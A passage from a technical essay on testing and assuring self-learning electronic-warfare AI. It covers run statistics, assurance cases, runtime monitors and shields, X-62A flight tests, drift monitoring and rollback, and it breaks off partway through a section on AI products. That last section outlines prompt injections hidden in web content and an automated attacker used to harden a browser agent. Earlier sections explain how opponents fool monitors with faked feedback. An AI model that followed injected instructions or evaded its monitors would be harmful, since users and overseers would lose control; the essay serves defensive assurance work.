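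The order of encounters also matters, since what a system learns from one opponent affects how it handles the next. Ten opponents can appear in 3,628,800 different orders. Testers can start with two, a list and its reverse, which together put every opponent both before and after every other one. Designed sequences like these help testers find harmful combinations, but they need random sequences to estimate how often failures happen.

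In a lecture abstract, Haigh calls for automated closed-loop testing at several levels of detail, with a simulated opponent that responds to the system. Time is a good reason to mix the levels. If one run on real hardware takes two hours, 300 runs take 25 days around the clock. Testers could do thousands of runs in a fast, simple simulation, repeat a few hundred on hardware, and do perhaps ten in flight. They should use some of the same sequences at every level, because many simulated runs prove little if the hardware fails in different places from the simulation.

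### Why testers should count runs

The decisions a copy makes during one run are not independent, because they all depend on the same evolving state. Suppose 5% of histories lead a copy into a bad state. A tester who follows one copy through a million decisions has only a 5% chance of seeing the problem. If it doesn't appear, the tester will have seen a million good decisions but learned almost nothing about how often copies go bad.

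Even an estimate of average accuracy gains less from long runs than the number of decisions suggests. If n copies make m decisions each, and the correlation between decisions by the same copy is ρ, the results are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. With ρ at 0.1, a million decisions by one copy are worth about ten. The same million spread over 1,000 copies are worth about 9,900.

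A simple bound applies when no run fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs finish without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. Ten clean flights only support a limit of 26%, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. If testers allow for one failure when they plan the trial, they need 473 runs to support the 1% limit, or 628 if they allow for two. When engineers change the learning procedure to fix a failure, they have a new process, so the count starts again with new sequences.

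The bound applies only to the average failure rate against opponents like those in the sample. If testers divide 300 clean runs equally among 20 kinds of opponent, each kind gets 15 runs, which support a failure rate of at most 18% for that kind. An opponent free to choose tactics will use the ones that work best. Supporting a bound of 1% for each kind separately would take about 6,000 runs.

Each run also has to last as long as the system will keep learning. A trial of 40 encounters provides no evidence about the system's state after 400, so an aircraft that carries its learning from mission to mission needs much longer runs. If aircraft share what they learn, one bad lesson could affect all of them, so a run of the whole group counts as a single piece of evidence. If every run uses the same simulator, all 300 runs could be clean because the system has learned the simulator's quirks.

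### IDA's assurance case

Clean test runs alone don't justify putting a system on an aircraft. "A pile of evidence is not an argument," Tate writes in the IDA briefing on cognitive EW. The briefing cites an international standard that requires an assurance case to include a claim about the system, an argument for that claim, evidence, and explicit assumptions.

Tate recommends that developers and testers start with the argument that would convince the people who have to approve the system, then list the evidence it needs. They use that list to work out which measurements to record over time, which instruments can record them, and what test ranges or simulators those instruments require. Starting with the argument matters for a learning system because the argument may depend on knowing the system's internal state after each update. If it does, engineers have to build in a way to save that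 state, which is hard to add to a finished processor.

Older assurance cases relied on exhaustive tests, formal proofs, statistically designed experiments, monitoring during operation, and trained operators. Tate explains why several of these are weaker for autonomous systems. Such systems have too many states to test them all, and nobody knows in advance which factors matter. A monitor interacts with the functions it watches, so it needs testing too.

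The case also has to cover each input that an opponent could attack. For perception, Tate lists sensors, algorithms, stored data and training data. For planning, the list includes the system's model of the contest and its reinforcement algorithm. For teamwork, it includes the messages that the system and people exchange. Some of these inputs are easier to reach than others. A radar crew can reach a receiver's sensors just by transmitting, and can reach its training data the same way if the receiver learns in flight. Changing the stored library directly would normally require breaking into a computer.

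For example, a claim about a learning warning receiver could be that, in at least 99% of missions of up to 40 encounters in one named region, the receiver always identifies at least 90% of signals from 30 listed missile radars.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Instrumentation | What an opponent could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver starts in a good state | Laboratory results for all 30 radars | Log of signals and answers | Development data |
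| Updates cannot delete the 30 entries | Formal proof about the update code | Record of the software version installed | The software itself |
| Learning rarely makes the receiver misidentify the 30 radars | 300 clean learning runs | Saved state after each update | Signals the receiver learns from |
| The simulated opponents are like the real ones (weakest step) | Intelligence reports and recordings | Independent record of what each simulator sent | Hidden modes, new tactics, deception |

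The runs in the third row are still needed even with the proof in the second, because the receiver could keep every old entry intact and still add a new one, say for a harmless radar, that matches some of the missile radars' signals better than the old entries do.

The fourth step is the weakest because more runs can't strengthen it. Tate recommends intelligent adversarial testing and cites a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as an example. The tool learns how an autonomous system's performance varies across simulated situations, then concentrates new tests where performance changes sharply. Testers could use a similar search to find damaging sequences of encounters, which would help with the third step. But the search runs inside the simulation, so it can't reveal tactics the simulation doesn't contain.

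The case should therefore list its weakest step as an assumption, along with the observations that would contradict it. For instance, the approval could lapse if intelligence shows a missile radar in the region using signals outside the range the runs covered.

### How medical regulators approve future changes

Makers of medical software also want to improve their products after approval, but each significant change to a device could require separate authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes when it authorises the original device. Such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices that are designed to evolve, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

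Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that a plan has three main parts. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact.

A plan for software that finds strokes on brain scans might let the company that sells it retrain the software on images from a new scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 92% of the strokes in a protected set of 2,000 scans. If the new version finds only 90%, the company keeps the old one. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

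The FDA completed its guidance in December 2024. The draft was about machine learning and the final version applies to AI in general, but Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few other differences. The current version appears to be the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance gives the agency's recommendations and doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

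The stroke software is a good model for updating a mission data file because in both cases engineers make a new version, test it against agreed standards, and then release or discard it. It is a weaker model for learning in flight, where the system uses each new version before anyone can test it. A plan for learning in flight would have to include approval of the update procedure itself and specify checks that the aircraft can run in service.

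### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires testing to give enough confidence that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data.

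After the first operational test, any further change to the system must go through appropriate verification and testing to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. DOT&E can require extra tests of each new or revised "operating state". If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This can happen when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

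Many electronic warfare systems don't need the senior review. The directive applies only to weapons, which probably excludes a warning receiver. An autonomous jammer may count as a weapon, but the senior review isn't required for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The retesting rules would still apply to such a jammer. A missile that chose its own radar targets with a learned classifier would normally need the senior review as well as retesting.

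It is unclear how the retesting rules would work for a system that changes itself. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Read literally, this definition could include every learned weight, so each update would create a new state that might need testing. A looser reading would count only modes such as searching, tracking and jamming. That would make retesting practical, but a jammer could learn to select a useless technique without entering a new state. The focus on safety features leaves a similar gap, because a jammer that has become ineffective may still be safe for its own side.

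In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year thereafter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unconfirmed, so the January 2023 text is the latest version that can be relied on. According to the Institute for Law & AI, drafts of the 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, so Congress may add its own requirements.

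The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing and sustaining national security AI, and officials were to submit these for review by early October. Those methods would be a natural place to specify how many learning runs a system needs.

One policy in the memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that troops depend on. This could be awkward for any system that learns from an opponent. The policy is probably aimed at vendors and hackers, but a radar crew that sends misleading signals to a learning receiver may also be modifying it, without access to its software. If the policy covers that, developers would have to show that signals alone cannot change the system in any important way.

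### Planning for changes that an opponent provokes

An FDA plan works because the manufacturer can describe future changes fairly well. Hospitals buy new scanners, but not to defeat the software. In electronic warfare, the opponent has a reason to cause whatever change a plan leaves out.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by listing the changes the system is allowed to make instead of the changes they expect in the opponent. They then don't have to predict which signals will cause the system to change. A plan for the warning receiver, for example, might let it add entries for unfamiliar radars and adjust its matching thresholds by up to 10%, but not reclassify any of the 30 missile radars as harmless.

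The impact assessment then has to consider the worst state that the plan permits, since an opponent may be able to push the system there. If 20 thresholds can each move up or down by 10%, they have 1,048,576 combinations of extreme settings. Testers could search these for the combination that makes the system miss the most missile radars. If that result is unacceptable, they can narrow the limits before the system flies. This is a much stronger check than testing only the settings that friendly exercises produce, although the worst combination might lie between the extremes.

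An opponent can also exploit the plan's rules. If the receiver stops learning whenever its accuracy on a set of recent signals falls by 5 points, a crew that can cause such a fall can switch off the learning just before introducing a new radar mode. The validation data should therefore come from sources the opponent can't influence, such as recordings stored before the mission. But stored recordings can't show whether the system has learned a new radar correctly, so they are more useful for protecting what it already knows than for approving what it has just learned.

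Limits on the system cannot guarantee that it will stay useful. A receiver could remain within every limit while an opponent introduces a radar that none of the permitted changes would help it recognise. The Pentagon's approach handles this better than the FDA's, because a substantial change in expected countermeasures can take a modified system outside its approval. A good plan needs limits on both s and o in P(s, o, e).

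The directive refers to "expected" countermeasures, but an opponent's most damaging change may be one that nobody expected, and a review can't begin until somebody notices it. If opponents change every eight weeks, as experts estimated for Ukraine in 2023, a new senior approval for each change would probably arrive too late. Officials could instead approve a range of countermeasures, along with evidence from runs across that range, and require a new review only when intelligence shows the opponent has moved outside it.

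### When a good process reaches a bad state

The main objection to validating the process is that crews depend on a particular system in a particular state. Suppose 50 aircraft carry a system that has passed 300 clean runs, each aircraft flies two missions a day, and the true failure rate is 1%, the highest the trial allows. An average of one mission a day will still fail, and it doesn't help that crew that the learning went well on the other 99.

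The crew learns more from a test of the learning process than from a test of the starting model, which excludes the learning altogether, but that doesn't show that testing the process is enough. Engineers can also test each learned state when the aircraft lands, keep it if it passes, and otherwise restore an earlier one. This brings back ordinary product testing for each new version.

Such an examination might miss a fault that an opponent planted. A receiver that has learned to treat one secret missile-radar mode as a weather radar could still pass a test on every radar in its library. Examiners should add signals similar to those the receiver learned from in flight, and look closely at any unfamiliar emitter it has marked as harmless.

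Engineers can also return the system to its starting state after every mission. If each mission carries a 1% chance of corrupting the system and the damage persists, the chance that it is corrupted after 20 missions is about 18%. If the system is reset each time, the chance is 1% after every mission. The reset also erases everything useful the system learned, except what analysts approve for the next flight.

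A proof can rule out some bad states entirely. Let I(s) mean that a certain property holds in state s, for example that the receiver always displays a warning when a signal exactly matches one of the protected entries. If I(s₀) is true, and engineers can prove that

I(s) implies I(U(s, x)) for every possible input x

then the property holds after every update, whatever the opponent transmits. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests. The proof is easier when most of the network is frozen and only a small final stage can change.

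Properties that are both provable and useful are hard to find. Engineers can prove that an exact match always produces a warning, because both happen inside the software, but they can't prove that the receiver will correctly identify a new missile radar, because that depends on what the radar transmits and who is operating it.

Haigh's recommendation to validate the learning process "rather than" the model is therefore too strong if taken literally. Learning runs are the best evidence for deciding whether to let a system learn in flight, and for how long. But deciding whether to keep what one aircraft has learned requires examining that aircraft's model.

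## Limits, monitoring and rollback during operation

Runtime assurance protects the crew during a flight. A simpler, trusted component watches a complex one, such as a learned model, and overrides it when it is about to cross a set limit. Engineers can also examine a learned model after landing and discard it if it is bad, but that doesn't help the crew who have just flown with it.

The US Air Force already uses a system that takes over from human pilots when they are about to crash. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a method that can also supervise controllers too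 complex to verify.

### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

Many of these systems follow a design called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely and updating them while a system was running. It has a complex controller that performs well but has no safety proof, a trusted backup, and a monitor that applies a switching rule. Many times a second, they go through these steps:

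1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command could take the system before the next check.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because a system can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup can always recover, and *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the region's boundary serves as the rule for switching to the backup.

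For an aircraft with a minimum altitude, a simplified recovery region is

height above the floor ≥ v²/(2a)

where v is the speed of descent and a is the upward acceleration of the backup's pull-up. At 100 metres a second, with a pull-up of 20 metres per second squared, the backup needs 250 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller could steepen the dive between checks. In the worst case the aircraft would lose another 10 metres and then need 260 to recover, so the backup has to take over at about 270 metres.

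The backup has to keep the system safe but doesn't need to be able to complete the mission, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, a backup that can only level off and circle can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, even though it won't win a fight.

In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in control permanently after a switch, which would usually end a combat mission. The design in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the learned controller once it is safe to do so, and retrains that controller during operation to make unsafe commands less likely.

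### Why the learned part can change freely

Engineers have to establish four things:

- From anywhere in the recovery region, the backup keeps the system within its limits indefinitely.
- No command from the complex controller, however bad, can take the system out of the region before the next check.
- The sensors, and the model that predicts the system's motion, are accurate to within a stated margin.
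- The complex controller cannot alter, block or delay the monitor, the backup or the switch.

If the system starts inside the region, the second condition keeps it there until the next check. At that check the monitor either accepts a command that is safe for one more step or switches to the backup, which is safe by the first condition. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

This argument holds however the complex controller chooses its commands. The controller could be a person, a neural network, or a network that an opponent has corrupted with false signals. Hobbs and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the complex controller. The proof in the previous section restricted how the update procedure U could change the learner's state. Simplex instead limits only the commands that reach the aircraft and leaves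 U unrestricted.

Relying on a backup leaves the learned controller less room to act. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the amount of room depends on how tightly engineers can certify the backup's safe region. In the altitude example, if engineers could prove a pull-up of only 10 metres per second squared, the backup would have to take over at about 530 metres instead of 270. The paper proposes using several backups and choosing between them according to the situation.

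Another approach is to check the backup during operation instead of proving beforehand that it is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that this works and use it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s whose neural networks occasionally give unsafe commands. This approach lets engineers use a better backup, but the checks have to finish in time on the aircraft's own computer.

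### Shielding a system that learns by trial and error

A reinforcement learning system has to try actions to find out what they do, and some may be dangerous. A shield blocks the dangerous actions and lets the system explore the rest.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains the method with a simulated hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The learner must keep energy use low without being told how it depends on the water level.

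The researchers built the shield by turning these facts into a game with 602 states, in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. Solving the game took less than a second. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow from 94 could bring it to 100. Learners found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. In a driving simulation from the same study, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

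The shield has to stay on after training because a learner whose bad choices never have consequences may keep making them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that agents trained with runtime assurance can come to depend on it. Testers should record how often the shield intervenes, because a thousand accident-free flights are weak evidence about the learner if the shield prevented an accident on half of them.

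Shields can also account for an adversary. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a small grid without being caught by a pursuer. In the shield's model, the pursuer always made the worst move for the agent, but in the experiment it followed a fixed patrol. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and keep avoiding the pursuer, while the unshielded agents kept getting caught.

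In another grid, the agent slips sideways 10% of the time near lava, so the shield can't remove the danger completely. It blocks any move with more than a 1% chance of eventually ending in lava, or 0.1% in a stricter version. These thresholds apply to each move, so small risks can add up. An agent that took a 1% risk 100 times would have a 63% chance of an accident.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can also miss a trap. In the *Pac-Man* experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), a ten-step shield raised scores but couldn't stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Several radars working together might trap an aircraft in a similar way. Looking further ahead would help, but Pranger and Könighofer's method already works only for problems with few states.

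### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is the best public example of changing a learned controller while keeping its safety limits fixed. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's system of "safety trips" has been in use since the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. In 2022 the aircraft received new computers that could run machine learning, but engineers left the safety trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every AI test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

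| Date | What controlled the aircraft | Public record of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Two AI programmes, against simulated opponents | 12 flights |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | Dogfighting AI, eventually against a crewed F-16 | 21 flights, over 100,000 lines of software changed |
| September 2024 | A human pilot under a new safety filter | 14 test points in five flights |
| Announced February 2026 | Missile-evasion AI | Over 100 test points |
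| April 2026 | AI using live infrared data | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

During the December 2022 flights, engineers switched the AI programs on board within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The figures for the dogfighting programme in Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, average nearly 5,000 changed lines of flight-critical software per flight. These figures probably cover some of the same flights. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI.

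Engineers could change the software this quickly because safety depended on the trips and the pilots. The AI's own record would not have justified the pace. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software without trouble, they would support only a claim that fewer than about 13% of flights go wrong. In every account, people changed the software between flights. The Simplex argument would also cover an AI that changed itself in flight, but there is no public evidence that anyone has tried this on the X-62A.

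In September 2024 the aircraft tested a gentler kind of protection. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

A computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over immediately. If the predicted path stays well within the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1.

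The limits were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and forces between 0.2 and 4 g. A human pilot tried to break them. The filter held the altitude and map limits, but the measured force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. The proof therefore needs a margin for modelling errors. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already put a similar filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

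The 2026 tests involved more realistic tasks. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's engineers tested changes to the missile-evasion AI and installed them on the aircraft within hours. They also tested algorithms that monitor how closely the AI's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April the AI intercepted a real T-38 jet using live infrared data, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensors. A parallel project tested an AI agent from another developer and updated safety rules that stop an AI from exceeding limits set by its operators. As of August, the Air Force planned to add a radar, more computing power and modern networking.

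### What limits cannot protect

Every limit on the X-62A concerns something that its own instruments can measure. A jammer could have similar limits. Its monitor could block transmissions above a certain power, on frequencies that friendly forces use, or with techniques that commanders are keeping secret, which the learner might otherwise reveal while exploring. These limits would hold however much the learner changed.

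No monitor can enforce a rule that the missile radar must lose track of the aircraft, because the jammer has no access to the radar's screen and no backup that is certain to succeed. Similarly, the missile-evasion AI could stay within every limit and still fail to evade a missile. In the notation of the first section, runtime assurance can rule out some harmful behaviour by s, but P(s, o, e) also depends on the opponent, who can make the system useless without pushing it across any limit.

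A safe action is also harder to choose for a jammer than for an aircraft. Level flight is usually safe, at least away from the enemy. Switching off a jammer protects friendly radios, but it could be fatal if a missile is on the way. A better backup might be the approved response from the mission data file, which has been tested but may no longer work.

### Checking a success rate after every engagement

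Effectiveness can't be guaranteed in this way, though users can watch for signs that it has fallen. They will want to check after every engagement, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is meant to be used once. If they apply it to ten separate batches of results, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

One solution is to keep a running score that behaves like a gambler's money. Suppose a developer claims that a jammer works at least 90% of the time, and the user worries that the true rate has fallen to 70%. The score starts at 1.

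- After each failure, multiply it by 3 (failures are three times as likely at a 70% success rate, 30% against 10%).
- After each success, multiply it by 7/9 (70% against 90%).
- Raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

so this is a fair bet. If the true rate is higher, the bet loses money on average. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the theorem behind the method, Ville's inequality, in these terms: in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. In the same way, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most one in 20. The false alarm probability is therefore at most 5% over any number of engagements, however often the user looks.

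At a true success rate of 70%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154

per engagement. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, so detection takes roughly 20 engagements. Three failures at the very start would raise the alarm at once, because 3 × 3 × 3 is 27.

| True success rate | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm |
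| 85% | Less than a one-in-three chance of ever raising an alarm |
| 80% | Raises an alarm after more than 160 engagements on average |
| 70% | Raises an alarm after roughly 20 |
| 50% | Raises an alarm after seven or eight |

A jammer that works 85% of the time falls short of the developer's claim, but this monitor will probably never flag it, because the score tends to rise only when the success rate is below about 81%. Users who want to detect smaller declines can choose multipliers suited to those declines, but detection will take longer.

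A long run of good results also makes the monitor slower to detect a later decline. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the score is about 0.000009. If the true success rate then fell to 70%, the score would take roughly another 95 engagements to reach 20. To reduce this delay, *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) starts a new score at every step and takes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that total 1, which keeps the lifetime guarantee. If the first 1,000 engagements have equal weights, the score that starts when the jammer gets worse must reach 20,000 to bring the sum to 20 by itself, which takes about 65 engagements.

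Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would speed up detection. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but with the alarm at 1,000, false alarms would still be at least 1,000 engagements apart on average, and detection would take about 45 engagements. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes how the theory extends to changes like these that start at an unknown time.

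The jammer can keep learning while the monitor runs, because the guarantee requires only that the chance of success was at least 90% in each engagement, given everything that had happened before. A jammer that works 99% of the time in easy regions and 75% in hard ones doesn't meet this requirement, even if its average is above 90%, so a long stay in a hard region could set off the alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proves the same kind of guarantee for data that change in unknown ways.

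Some other monitors don't allow for learning. They watch a score that the model produces, such as its confidence, and assume that the order of the scores carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this assumption for models that adapt. Learning changes the scores over time, so an alarm may show only that the model has learned. A monitor may also miss an error if a receiver becomes more confident in a wrong label, because its confidence looks healthy.

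### When outcomes are hidden or faked

The monitor needs data on whether each engagement succeeded, and failures are often harder to observe than successes. Suppose 100 drones each carry a learning jammer. Seventy succeed and return, and 30 fail, 20 of which disappear without a report. The user sees 70 successes in 80 known results, or 87.5%, so the monitor's score falls and it raises no alarm, although the true success rate is 70%.

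Counting every missing result as a failure creates the opposite problem. If the jammer works 90% of the time but 15% of results go missing at random, it will seem to work only 76.5% of the time, which will almost certainly cause a false alarm eventually. Users can run both versions. If only the version that counts missing results as failures raises an alarm, the priority is to find out what happened in the engagements with missing results.

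An opponent who can fake feedback can fool the monitor as well as the learner. If the true rate is 70%, disguising two in every five failures as successes raises the apparent rate to 82%, just enough to keep the score from rising. The opponent could also set off a false alarm by faking three failures in a row on a new score. The 5% guarantee holds only if the data are genuine. For the same reason as in learning, it would be best to keep a separate score for results confirmed by analysts or another sensor, though that score will react more slowly.

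### Returning to an earlier version

When an alarm is genuine, the simplest response is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the system, as AI companies sometimes do with commercial models. Rollback requires saved versions, a log of updates and a way to decide which version to restore.

Saved versions can take little storage if most of the network is frozen. The final stage described earlier had 2,580 weights, or about 10 kilobytes, so 1,000 saved versions would fit in about 10 megabytes. Saving a full network of 5 million weights 1,000 times would take about 20 gigabytes.

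The newest saved version is often the wrong one to restore. If a false signal corrupted the model at update 40 and the alarm came at update 63, version 62 is corrupted too. Engineers need to go back to version 39, so the log should record what signal caused each update, what changed, and which later decisions used it. If the log also includes the random numbers the learner used, they can replay the good updates without the bad one. The learner must not be able to alter the log or the saved versions.

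A frozen reference copy, which processes the same signals as the current version but never learns, can help explain what went wrong. If the two normally disagree about 2% of signals and suddenly disagree about 15%, the current version has probably changed in an important way. The increase doesn't show which one is right, because the current version might have learned to recognise a new radar.

A jammer's frozen copy affects the opponent only when the jammer uses its choices, so comparing the two versions' decisions isn't enough. The system could let the frozen copy handle a random tenth of engagements. If the current version works 85% of the time and the frozen copy 70%, this lowers the overall success rate by 1.5 percentage points but lets users compare the two versions' results directly. If only the current version gets worse, its learning is the likely cause, and rollback should help.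 If both get worse, the opponent or the environment has probably changed, and the old version may do no better.

Rollback can undo a change in s but not in o. It is therefore a good remedy for corrupted learning but a poor one when an opponent introduces a new radar. The crew may most need the system to keep learning at that point.

### When aircraft in a fleet learn different things

If copies of a system learn different things on different aircraft, as Vedula and colleagues warn, test results from one copy no longer apply to the others. A fleet-wide certificate can still cover whatever stays the same: the starting version, the update procedure, the limits and the backup. A proof that the jammer can't transmit on friendly frequencies would hold on all 50 aircraft, even if they carried 50 different models. A claim that the jammer works 90% of the time would need separate evidence from each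 aircraft.

Engineers could measure the differences after each mission by giving every model the same 10,000 stored signals. The certificate might require each model's output to match the frozen reference copy's on at least 98% of them, and on every signal from a list of known missile radars. An aircraft whose model failed would lose its certification until engineers had examined or reset the model. Models that match on stored signals could still differ on a new radar, where separate learning is most likely to produce differences.

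Monitoring a fleet also requires higher thresholds. If each of 50 aircraft has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across the fleet could be as high as 92%. Raising each aircraft's alarm threshold from 20 to 1,000 brings the fleet's chance back to 5%, but detecting a fall to 70% on one aircraft then takes about 45 engagements. Pooling the results would detect a decline across the whole fleet much faster. But if 49 jammers worked 92% of the time and one worked 30% of the time, the pooled rate would be almost 91%, and the bad one would go unnoticed. Users therefore need to monitor both the individual aircraft and the pooled results.

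Sharing data between aircraft would keep their copies of the system more alike and make a single certificate easier to justify, but it could also spread corrupted learned changes. It would be safer to share only observations in flight and share learned changes after landing.

### How an opponent might exploit the fallback

An opponent who knows what triggers the backup may find it easier to force a switch than to beat the learned system. The filter on the X-62A, for instance, uses a level 180-degree turn as its backup. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius of the turn is

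R = v²/(g × tan 60°) ≈ 2.35 kilometres

and the turn takes about 37 seconds. An opponent who drove the aircraft towards its map boundary could predict roughly where it would be for much of that time. An opponent could also make the aircraft seem closer to the boundary than it is by falsifying its GPS position.

An opponent might make a jammer appear to fail a few times so that it returns to its old mission data, especially if the opponent has already captured a copy of that data. If the learned version works 85% of the time and the fallback 60%, forcing the fallback in half of engagements would lower the overall success rate to 72.5%. A design that never returns control to the learned version would be worse, because one trick would keep the jammer on the fallback for the rest of the mission.

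Developers could make the fallback less predictable by proving several backups safe and choosing between them at random. They could also have an alarm about effectiveness stop further learning, and restore an older version only once a failure is confirmed. This delay is usually acceptable for a problem such as a drop in a jammer's success rate, whereas a breached safety limit needs an immediate response.

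Testers should give simulated opponents full knowledge of the switching rules and reward them for triggering the switch to the backup. They should also test the backup against current threats as thoroughly as they test the learned system, because an opponent who can easily force the switch can choose which of the two to face.

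## AI products that change while under attack

Companies that run AI products also face people who study a system, find a way around its safeguards and share the method. How far the EW experience applies to these companies depends partly on how their products change.

Most products change when the developer ships an update. The release notes for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent, list new builds on 24 February, 3 March and 10 March 2026, one of which only fixed bugs. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant. Every new model goes through offline tests, use by GitHub's own staff and live experiments. These products stay the same between releases, so testers can examine each version as they would a mission data file.

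An agent that keeps notes between tasks can change even when its developer hasn't updated it and the model's weights stay fixed. A note it saved on Monday may alter what it does on Friday. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two such agents. Hermes loads its saved memory into its instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool.

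A few developers train a model's weights on data from live use. They do this in-house and can test each new version before releasing it. An agent with memory is a closer civilian counterpart to a cognitive EW jammer that learns in flight, because it usually acts on its new state before anyone has examined it.

### Training a browser agent against an AI attacker

A browser agent reads web pages and emails and then acts for its user, which exposes it to prompt injections hidden in that content. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attack and retraining:

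1. An AI attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a hidden instruction.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again, several times.
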